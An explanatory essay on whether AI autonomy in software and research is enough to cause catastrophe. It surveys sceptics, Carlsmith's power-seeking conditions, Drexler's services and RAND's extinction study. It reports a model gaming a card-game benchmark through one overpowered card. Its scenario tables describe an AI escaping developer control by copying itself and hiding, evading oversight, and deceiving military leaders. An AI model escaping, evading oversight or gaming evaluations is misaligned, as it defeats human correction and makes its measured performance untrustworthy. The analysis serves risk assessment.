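# Is AI autonomy in software and research enough to be dangerous?

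## What do sceptics concede, and what is the reply?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results, without a person directing each step. Most current agents are large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text) with access to a computer. They have become very good at some kinds of work. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

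Many sceptics concede that AI is competent at software and research, but say that to cause a catastrophe it would also have to cope with the physical world, with people and with opponents, and learn as it went. The reply is that programming, hacking and AI research matter most, because an AI could use them either to cause harm directly or to develop whatever abilities it lacks.

### The terms of the dispute

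An agent told to write a C compiler (a program that translates C code into processor instructions) writes a first version, runs it, reads the errors and revises. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March 2026 agents had completed, imperfectly, jobs that would have taken a person weeks or months, including building a compiler and a web browser and porting a large video game.

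Digital autonomy is the ability to complete long tasks unaided when all the work is done on computers, chiefly in programming, cyber operations and AI research. Porting the game is a good example, because the agent's inputs and outputs were all files. General agency is the ability to pursue goals across unfamiliar settings, including physical, social and hostile ones, while learning along the way. Someone who moves to a country whose language she barely speaks and opens a restaurant there needs general agency to find premises, win over suppliers, see through a dishonest landlord and learn what the neighbours will eat. A system can be strong in one ability and weak in the other. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) remarks that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a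 million-dollar reward, but cannot be his video editor.

A task is verifiable if a program can check quickly, and with few resources, whether it was done successfully. Making an AI model train faster is verifiable, because a program can count how many tokens (fragments of text) each chip processes per second. No such check exists for deciding which research question a laboratory should work on for the next year.

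An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In February 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours on software tasks. This does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it is reliable on tasks of that length. The estimate was imprecise (Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours), and horizons have kept growing since.

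### Four versions of the concession

Hardly any of the sceptics who matter here think agents are useless. They differ over what the agents lack.

Some sceptics attribute the success of agents to work that can be checked automatically. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, Salvaggio explains, a model attempts a problem, a program marks the answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. This works for code and mathematics because a program can mark the answers. Salvaggio argues that this success does not show that models are advancing in the other ways they would need in order to improve themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, after agents failed at two research projects that had no automatic marking. They expect quick gains on narrow goals such as efficiency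 but doubt that these add up to explosive progress, partly because of Amdahl's law, the rule that the slowest component limits the whole. If half of a research project stays at human speed, making the other half a hundred times faster does not quite double the pace.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concedes more than anyone else in this group. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering of large computing clusters within a few years, and thinks it reasonable that AI will automate some kinds of research on training within two or three. He still does not expect models that are "dramatically different in nature". In an earlier essay, *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), Lambert gave his reasons: the part of research that AI can automate is too narrow, extra agents working in parallel bring diminishing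 returns, and much of what holds AI companies back is resources and politics. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI.)

Another complaint is that agents do not learn on the job. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks learning that stops after training hardly deserves the name, and puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a stake in this view, having co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. Epoch AI tested the claim in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) by having leading models play an obscure card-based game up to 30 times. The models were told to take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted towards the final score. They did not improve. They stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21, and tried few of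 the available decks even when they had most of their games left for exploring.

That was in July, and the unqualified claim has since become harder to defend. In October Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned, so the result shows skill at finding loopholes at least as much as mastery of the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, the same model generally needed about as many actions as people do once it had grasped a level's mechanics. On the tasks in ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, the speed at which agents learn from an environment appears to double roughly every three months. None of this amounts to learning a trade over a year, which is closer to what Sutton has in mind.

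Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told an audience in April 2026 that language models are "completely helpless" in the physical world, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). His evidence, as The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports, is that nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere, a domestic robot, or a machine with the practical skill of a ten-year-old or even a house cat. He blames the training data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In that time, the child's two optic nerves, each with about a million fibres carrying about a byte per second per fibre, have delivered around 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

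LeCun's deeper objection is that an agent cannot act well if it cannot predict the results of its actions. He exempts coding and mathematics because, as he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. A simpler explanation may be that a programming agent seldom has to foresee whether its code will run, because it can run the code, read the error and undo the damage. An agent has fewer chances to retry without consequence on a factory floor or against an opponent who has noticed its attempt.

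The broadest sceptical case concerns pace. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" which holds that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond any human at virtually every cognitive task, and that these systems will transform the world within years. He contrasts this with what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is advancing fast and that machines could in principle replicate any human ability, and disputes only speed and scale. Responsible sceptics expect slower self-improvement, patchier and weaker superintelligence, and a more gradual transformation. Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker, the policy researcher Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among them, and links to pieces by the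 economists Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen and to an interview with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He leans towards this camp, but says that it has no knockdown argument and that even its best arguments do not dispute the direction of change.

Those who expect slower progress disagree about how slow it will be. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. The writer Ramez Naam says in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI already has narrow superintelligence, but calculates that its self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence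 explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it at more than 50%. They agreed that the difference is not huge and that the world needs a plan either way.

### From the concession to safety, and back

A list of abilities that AI lacks shows that people are safe only if catastrophe requires those abilities, and not all sceptics claim that it does. Lambert comes close when he writes that the step from recent incidents with agents to extinction "feels very religious". But Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence and expects that the attempt could do damage anyway. In a note of September 2026, Narayanan predicts that people will remain a bottleneck in AI-driven work, because the tasks between the well-defined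 tasks are hard to hand over. He adds that this bottleneck is essential for staying in control, and that control could break in a fully closed loop of AI research.

The reply attacks the further premise in two ways. One, the direct route, holds that some catastrophes need only digital abilities as they are:

1. Agents can carry out long programming and hacking tasks unaided, or soon will.
2. For at least one kind of catastrophe, every step either happens on computers or is something that a person will do for money, under persuasion or out of conviction.
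3. An agent, or somebody directing agents, can reach those computers and those people in the world as it stands.
4. Defenders do not stop enough of the attempts.

Therefore digital autonomy is enough for that catastrophe. The first premise has the most evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a competition in which an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and says that criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their attacks. The fourth premise is unsettled because the experts do not know whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The second is also unsettled. Several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, but the experts find it difficult to assess how much material obstacles still hold novices back.

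The indirect route grants the list of missing abilities and denies that they will stay missing:

1. Much of AI research consists of verifiable tasks.
2. Agents that excel at verifiable tasks will therefore come to do AI research as well as the best people.
3. Research done by such agents will go much faster, in spite of scarce chips and other bottlenecks.
4. The progress will be general, so that it yields systems able to learn on the job, deal with people and handle the physical world.
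5. Systems with those abilities could bring about catastrophes that today's systems cannot.

Patel (2026) is a useful spokesman for this argument because he used to doubt it and still says that AI is worse than humans at almost everything. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* draws the first two premises from mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI proves theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less, because mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want cheaper training or smarter models, which they can measure. He supports the fourth premise with the example of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which researchers designed to improve translation but which turned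 out to be good at generating text and images too.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that somebody has to define a measure before a machine can improve on it, and that most of the work is turning vague aims into measures that are hard to cheat. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Epoch's card game is close to being such a measure, so automated research could aim at the ability that sceptics say is missing. But the first model to reach a perfect score did so through a single card, which is the kind of problem Wu worries about.

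The four versions of the concession challenge different premises. If agents succeed only on tasks a program can mark, the first two steps of the indirect route are doubtful. If progress is slow, the third step fails. AI's inability to do physical work matters to the direct route only if no one can be found to do the physical steps. An inability to learn on the job matters most where defenders adapt.

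### What "suffices" means

The claim is that digital autonomy is enough to be dangerous in the world as it now is, where networks connect banks, hospitals and power companies, people take paid work from clients they never meet, and a few people would willingly help cause a disaster. An agent on a disconnected computer in a locked room can harm nobody, however well it programs. But the agent's reliance on outside conditions is no objection to the claim, because those conditions already exist.

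But this condition can be stretched too far. If the willing accomplice is a trained virologist with her own laboratory who could have done it all alone, the AI has added little and its autonomy does not explain the harm. A fair test is whether the same people, with the same money and connections, could have done comparable harm without the AI.

### Three outcomes

"Catastrophe" covers at least three outcomes. Mass harm means very many deaths or very large losses. Lasting loss of human control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. The third outcome is human extinction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly distinguishes the point after which human decisions no longer change the course of events, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of every person. He thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that human decisions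 will stop changing the course of events during 2027.

Mass harm, loss of control and extinction require different things of an AI, so an answer for one does not carry over to the others. A single success can cause mass harm, even if a person chooses the target and the AI does only part of the work, and human institutions may survive it. Loss of control has to last, so the AI would have to withstand people's attempts to switch it off. This would take abilities such as evading oversight and executing long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and the experts judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed. Extinction would require killing everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines. An AI that meant to survive afterwards would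 also have to run its power stations and repair its chips without human help.

The outcomes can also occur separately. People could lose control of AI without anyone dying, and a person with an engineered disease could in principle kill everyone without any AI having taken over. The best-known argument for extinction, set out in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from AI general enough to do anything a human can do, rather than from digital autonomy. It then moves on to AI that far surpasses humans, including in military matters. Getting from a good programming agent to AI like that requires the indirect route or something like it.

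### Ability and intention

An AI that could do great harm may never try to. Bensinger and colleagues claim that AI will not stop at the human level, which concerns ability, and separately that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals, which concerns how it would use that ability. Erdil and Kokotajlo also debated intention when they argued over how much comfort to take from the fact that current AI systems mostly seem to be pretty nice. A person who misuses an AI supplies the intention, but when everyone loses control, the drive has to come from the AI or from people who hand over one decision after another without meaning to lose anything.

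A dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI, or a person using it, cause catastrophic harm, whether or not either wants to. Whether digital autonomy is such an ability depends on what would happen if a person or agent seriously tried to use it to cause such harm.

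## Does catastrophe require general agency, or is one superhuman skill enough?

People who fear that AI will take power from humanity usually imagine a system that has more than skill. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) describes a system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* treats his account as representative of arguments in which the danger comes from AI agents.

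### Carlsmith's three conditions

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It need not be good at everything. Carlsmith includes this condition because a weak system's attempt to gain power would not be a serious threat.

Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve an objective, using a model of the world. Someone who wants to be in New York on Friday does this when she buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not planning in this sense unless it chooses its words to bring about some outcome.

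A system has strategic awareness if it models the world well enough to represent what it would gain from power. Carlsmith's test is whether the system could answer certain questions about as well as a person, such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

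Planning and awareness matter to Carlsmith because power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans and can see this has a reason to gain and keep power. People would then face an adversary. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up. An AI that does not seek power may still do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already has, and it will not resist when people take that power away. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct such a problem before it threatened humanity's whole future.

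He chose the three properties as conditions for one kind of catastrophe, in which an AI seeks power that nobody meant it to have, and he meant them to be closer to necessary than sufficient. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues, with a different list, that an AI poses the dangers the paper describes only if it has all three of what the paper calls the pillars of agency, one of which is a drive to pursue goals.

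### The argument that the AI needs no agency

Carlsmith's properties all belong to the AI. The opposing argument is that they can lie anywhere in a combination of people and machines:

1. Turning a skill into a catastrophe takes planning and an understanding of power, as Carlsmith says.
2. It makes no difference to the victims whether the machine or its users do the planning.
3. Many people and organisations can plan and understand power, and a few of them would do enormous harm if they could.
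4. What those few lack is some skill, which an AI could supply.

Therefore a tool with no goals of its own can be enough for catastrophe.

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, is a small precedent because it had no goals of its own and served those of its makers. Attacks like it took years and millions of dollars to prepare, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). If one superhuman skill is enough, the danger may arrive sooner than Carlsmith's account suggests, because it doesn't require a machine that plans well.

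The fourth premise is the weak one. People who want to do enormous harm also lack money, materials, accomplices and secrecy, which a better tool does not provide by itself. The argument therefore works only where a missing skill is the main obstacle.

A defender of Carlsmith might reply that a group of people with a powerful tool meets all three of his conditions, so the argument still depends on agency, only in people rather than in the AI. That is true, but the difference matters a great deal. Police can arrest conspirators, who also have to talk to one another, which may give them away. A person can direct only so many systems at once. An AI that did its own planning would escape these limits, and protection against it would depend on how its developers had built and confined it.

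Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider four factors besides capability: autonomy (how far the system chooses and carries out actions without a person), access (the channels through which it can affect the world), persistence (how long the activity lasts) and strategic competence (how well it copes when others respond to its actions). They warn against treating these as a checklist, since a system with very little autonomy could help a malicious user, and one brief action could have lasting consequences. Persistence also doesn't require a desire to survive, because a scheduled program, or an institution that has come to depend on a system, will keep it running.

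### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI had to be an agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task and that together can do whatever people would want from a general superintelligence. In his example, a translation service might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it takes in a text, puts out a text and stops. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates how services combine, with one supplying a model of the world, another making plans and a third making decisions, each with limited resources and a short-term goal. In this picture, the services can also make agents.

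Drexler argued that even rapid self-improvement needs no agent. If AI advances, it will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. The whole set of tools then improves without any system having to rewrite itself.

He found this reassuring, because a system with a bounded job has no use for extra power. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he accepts that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and preserve itself, but he denies that high capability requires such a goal. In his view, people can organise AI as they organise a space programme, with competing planners, human decision-makers, and separate units that carry out limited tasks on a budget.

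But a collection of services that can do almost anything gives that ability to whoever controls it. Drexler lists help for bad actors among the risks of his own model, and warns that people could use the services to build dangerous agents. He also worries that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Carlsmith describes how people could do this on purpose, using the example of a company that automates its chief executive with four systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the systems pursue the company's long-term profit, although none of them does so alone.

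Four years after his report, Drexler revisited it in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but conceded that language models had turned out to be one general technology that could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still knew of no persuasive argument for preferring a single powerful agent. But general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he thought somebody would probably build them.

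### Three test cases

The table covers three hypothetical systems, each far better than any person at one thing and useless at everything else. For each, it shows who would supply whatever else a catastrophe requires.

| The system only… | Goal | Plan | Persistence | Physical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breaks encryption | Its owners, perhaps a spy agency or a gang | Its owners, who pick the targets and the moment | Its owners, who keep intercepting messages | Hardly any for theft; soldiers or hijacked machines for killing |
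| designs molecules | Whoever decides what the system should optimise | Scientists, who pick a design and work out how to make and use it | The scientists; after release, a contagious disease keeps itself going | People in a laboratory |
| does AI research | The company that runs it | Partly the system, which chooses experiments | The system, on the company's servers | Chip factories, power stations and technicians |

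Suppose the codebreaker can recover any secret key within an hour (AI found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026, but none nearly this serious). A gang that owned it could read a bank's messages and forge the digital signatures that computers use to check that an instruction is genuine. The gang could not have done this without the AI, however much it spent, so the harm depends on the AI. Yet the AI has no agency. Without the gang it would do nothing, because nobody would give it messages to decrypt, and it would have no way of finding out if the bank changed its system.

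Something close to the molecule designer already exists. Grey and Segerie describe an experiment in which researchers took a drug-discovery model and rewarded it for toxicity instead of therapeutic benefit. Within six hours it generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, some deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers supplied the goal by changing the reward, and without further human action the result would have remained a file on a computer.

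Making a weapon from a design file is a different kind of work from producing the file. For biological weapons, Grey and Segerie list obstacles including specialised laboratory skills, practical know-how, controlled materials and complicated testing. They cite an estimate that in 2022 about 30,000 people in the world could follow even basic instructions for assembling a virus. A design tool is of little use to people who cannot make what it designs. For people who can, it adds less than one might think from the figure of 40,000, because they could already make lethal poisons. It adds the most if it designs something that skilled people could make but could not have thought of, and that is much more harmful than what they already have.

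Unlike a poison, a pathogen copies itself. If a group released an engineered pathogen and the police arrested every member the next day, the outbreak would continue without further planning by the group or the AI. But a pathogen cannot work out why a quarantine is succeeding and find a way around it, as a capable AI might. Carlsmith grants that pathogens and computer viruses resemble his power-seeking AI more closely than contamination does, but says they lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

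The AI research system is the hardest of the three to keep narrow. Choosing the next experiment is a kind of planning, so the system already has some agency. If the company's staff vanished, it could keep working until a bill went unpaid or a cooling pump failed. That would not in itself be a catastrophe, because a better model on a server has not yet harmed anyone, but what the system builds could be dangerous.

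Vold and Harris (2021) argue in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* that runaway self-improvement could in principle begin with a narrow AI, but only if the AI is well above human level in a relevant field and can change enough in the real world. They illustrate the idea with AlphaZero, which got better at board games by playing against itself, but note that it meets neither condition. A superhuman AI researcher would meet the first condition, and its employer might give it the computers and permissions to meet the second.

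This case therefore supports a weaker claim than the codebreaker does. The skill is enough only if it can produce the other abilities (the indirect route) and someone or something directs it towards them. Carlsmith expects AI that plans and understands its situation mainly because it would be useful. Selling a product or running a scientific project means acting in a complicated, unfamiliar setting with few chances to start again, and planning helps with that. A company with no malicious intent might therefore ask its research system for a general agent simply because customers would pay for one.

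### Misuse and AI acting alone

People can make up for what a narrow tool lacks only if they are present and willing. The argument that one superhuman skill is enough is therefore strongest for misuse, which by definition involves such people, and weakest for an AI acting on its own. The codebreaking and molecule-design tools do nothing until somebody uses them. An AI without human allies would have to find a chemist and persuade or pay her to make its molecule, and a system that could do that would have more than one skill.

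Accidents fall between catastrophes that require general agency and those that require only one superhuman skill. Vold and Harris suggest that a narrow AI could pose an existential risk if people put it in charge of something critical enough, such as stock markets or military decisions, and its aims conflicted with theirs. A system that misread a radar signal could start a war without understanding politics. But the harm would depend on the authority people had given it, and a narrow system would not act to keep that authority afterwards.

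### Would a decisive skill stay narrow?

A sceptic can object that such narrow tools exist only in thought experiments, and that any skill strong enough to be decisive would in practice need general ability. To win a long contest against alert defenders, a hacking system would have to understand the organisation it was attacking, recognise traps, and change its plan when the defenders discovered it. Those abilities are a large part of general agency. On this view, someone who thinks AI lacks general agency has no reason to fear a decisive narrow skill either.

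Narrow systems that already exceed people count against this view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence, which *AI as IA* (2025) explains as AI that vastly surpasses people in one field and is unusable outside it. Vold and Harris recount that AlphaGo, one such system, sometimes made winning moves against Lee Sedol that neither its engineers nor expert players had foreseen. Carlsmith also admits that people have often been wrong to infer that an AI will need an ability for a task because humans use it. He notes that self-driving cars manage without much broad understanding of what is going on around them.

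These examples carry over best to tasks that resemble Go, in which the rules are fixed, the whole position is visible and a program can tell who has won. Codebreaking is similar, since a key either opens the message or does not. Molecule design is similar only if the computer's estimate of toxicity is right, which has to be tested in a laboratory. War and politics are different, because the opponent changes the rules and there may be only one attempt. The objection is therefore weak against a superhuman codebreaker and strong against a superhuman strategist that can do nothing else. AI research is harder to place, because a program can check some of its results but not others.

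Present-day programming agents fall between narrow tools and general agents. An agent that spends many hours porting a video game is planning, at least within a computer. It also probably knows a good deal about power. Carlsmith observed in 2021 that training an AI on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the AI ignorant of its situation, and developers have continued to train language models that way. Such an agent has each of Carlsmith's three properties to some degree. It is uncertain whether it could keep planning effectively for months while people tried to stop it, and whether it would ever use what it knows about power for an aim that nobody gave it. Neither uncertainty matters much for misuse. A criminal with a codebreaker gets only the keys and has to do the rest, while a criminal with a programming agent only has to supply a goal and occasional corrections.

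### What each outcome needs

Of the kinds of catastrophe, mass harm seems to require the least agency from the AI. The AI needs a strong skill and access to something that matters, but people can provide the goal, the plan and the physical work. Persistence hardly matters, since one success may be enough.

Lasting loss of control could happen in two ways, which require different things of the AI. To take control against resistance, the AI itself would need a goal, the ability to plan, persistence and the skill to compete with opponents, though human collaborators might help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests this. But the AI would not have to be superintelligent. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a future in which people have put millions of roughly human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems, and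 then come into conflict with them.

The other way is gradual. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people handing decisions to AI because it seems more efficient or reliable. Each step may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could change course, until there is no realistic way back. The AI needs neither its own aims nor strategic skill, because human institutions keep it in place. A collection of Drexler's services could be enough. But people who depend on AI have not lost control for good if they can still overrule or replace it, so this scenario needs an explanation of why they never would. It also differs from a dictator using AI services to rule everyone else, which would be a disaster with a human still in control.

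Extinction leaves no survivors, whereas Cappelen and colleagues use "near-extinction" for a drastic fall in the human population that lasts thousands of years. If a person were responsible, the AI might contribute only the design of a contagious organism, which might then keep spreading on its own. To cause extinction, the organism would have to reach everyone without anyone directing it towards the survivors.

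To carry out the extinction itself, an AI would need a goal that led to it, plans that withstood opposition, and physical means that lasted after its human helpers were dead. It might not intend to kill anyone. In the scenarios Vold and Harris examine, people die as a side effect, for instance because an AI covers the Earth with solar panels and reactors. But an AI that could do that would have far more than one skill. An AI skilled only at codebreaking or molecule design could never become such a system, and one skilled only at AI research could at most build one.

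## Which catastrophes could be carried out through computers alone?

Every catastrophe that kills people ends in a physical event, even if it begins on a computer. If a patient dies because hackers attacked a hospital, the attack stopped a machine or kept a doctor from seeing a test result. In some scenarios, an AI could cause the physical event by sending a command to a machine that its owners have already connected to a network, but in others a person has to do the work by hand, and an AI without a body depends on that person.

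*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides each of six risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological and similar weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of the weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The hazard can be entirely digital, because a model can provide the knowledge as text, but releasing the weapon requires physical action. Chin's examples of catastrophic harm are several million deaths and severe disruption of the world's social and political order. By that standard, stealing money or erasing records would be catastrophic only if it led to much wider harm.

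The table divides six scenarios in a similar way. It lists only broad kinds of action, and the last column gives the outcomes each scenario could lead to, however unlikely.

| Scenario | Steps on computers | Physical steps | Who or what could do them | Outcomes it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattack | Finding weaknesses, breaking in, spreading, disabling systems or corrupting data | None for theft or lost data; for deaths, equipment has to stop or fail | The victims' own connected machines | Mass harm |
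| Engineered pandemic | Design, planning, buying supplies | Making, testing and releasing the pathogen | Trained people, whether willing or deceived; perhaps robots later | Mass harm; extinction only if something also reaches isolated survivors |
| Nuclear use | Misleading leaders or warning systems; breaking into command systems | Launching the weapons | Armed forces acting on orders or false information; existing missiles | Mass harm |
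| Extreme climate manipulation | Organising production and hiding its purpose | Making and releasing chemicals on an industrial scale | Chemical companies and their workers; automated plants | Mass harm; extinction if nobody stops it |
| Escape of an AI from its developer's control | Copying itself to other computers, paying for them, staying hidden | Powering and repairing those computers | Data-centre staff, who do this for any customer | None by itself |
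| Lasting loss of human control | Evading oversight, persuading people, running institutions that people rely on | Keeping power and chips supplied; withstanding attempts to pull the plug | Officials, soldiers and technicians who obey the AI or depend on it; perhaps robots later | Lasting loss of control; extinction could follow |

Cyberattack and escape come closest to needing only a computer. A cyberattack can destroy a bank's records without any physical step, but to kill people it relies on pumps, power lines and medical equipment that somebody else has installed and connected. The damage then depends on how quickly the owners can go back to working by hand.

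An escaped AI would rely on people to do its physical work without knowing they were helping it. A technician who replaces failed disks for every customer would also replace them for an AI renting a server. But a copy of an AI on a rented server is no more skilled than the original, and the company that owns the server can still switch it off. Escape matters because it removes the simplest remedy, which is for the developer to shut the system down.

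The scenarios can also contribute to one another. An AI trying to gain control might threaten a cyberattack without carrying it out, or launch one to keep its opponents busy.

### RAND's study of extinction

Pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate manipulation are harder to classify because each has a digital part but also requires heavy physical work. They are also the usual candidates for human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail, however severe the disaster. They treat each step from the first failure to the last as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

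The most direct attempt to give such an account is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and their hypothesis, which one good counterexample would refute, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

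The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. They took three dangers that people already regard as threats to the species and worked out how an AI might exploit each one.

Vermeer argues that nuclear weapons would not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. In his view, the explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there would not be enough radiation to ruin all the world's farmland, so some people would survive and might rebuild.

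An AI acting only through computers might be able to cause millions of deaths by starting a nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways AI could lead to nuclear use, according to the RAND study. A government might deliberately give AI a part in its decisions. An AI might deceive the people in charge with political messages or false technical signals. Or it might gain unauthorised access to command systems, if safeguards were weak by then. In the case of deception, the AI would not need to control any weapons, because soldiers would launch the missiles themselves, believing that their country was under attack. However, the AI would have to fool organisations that have spent decades preparing for false alarms.

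The team found it harder to decide whether pathogens could cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But the team judged that someone could probably design pathogens that together would kill nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world.

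The main obstacle is that some people would never be infected. Communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them while the workers who maintained its power supply were also dying. It would also need human helpers or general-purpose robots from the beginning to make and release the pathogen. The study could neither establish that this is a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

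Ordinary climate change did not qualify either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial chemicals trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

According to The Sociable, the RAND report describes this as a true extinction threat that might refute the hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute. That doubt is reasonable, because anyone attempting this would need chemical plants with a combined output somewhere near that of the plastics industry, or smaller plants running for many years, and would have to keep inspectors from noticing. An AI could organise the orders and disguise their purpose, but it would still be directing an enormous physical operation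 that many people could interrupt.

From the three scenarios the team drew four requirements that an AI would have to meet:

1. It has the aim of causing extinction.
2. It controls the key physical systems, such as the means of launching weapons or the plants that make the chemicals.
3. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and can hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It can survive without human maintainers, because some of the killing would have to happen after society had begun to collapse.

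The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Digital autonomy could meet most of the third requirement and, where the systems are on a network, part of the second. It does not help with the fourth, which depends on whether machines can keep power stations and chip factories running.

Vermeer concludes that extinction by any of these means would be immensely challenging to cause, but he does not rule it out. He finds it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four properties, perhaps by accident. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the warming chemicals, watching more closely for pandemics and investing in AI safety research.

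### How far the study reaches

The word "conclusively" made the hypothesis much harder to refute. The climate scenario would kill everyone if carried out, and the hypothesis survived only because AI's role in it was vague. The team also analysed each method mostly on its own. The RAND report concedes that a capable adversary might combine methods, in which case a disease would not have to be quite so lethal. It adds that a small surviving population might die out in the next natural disaster.

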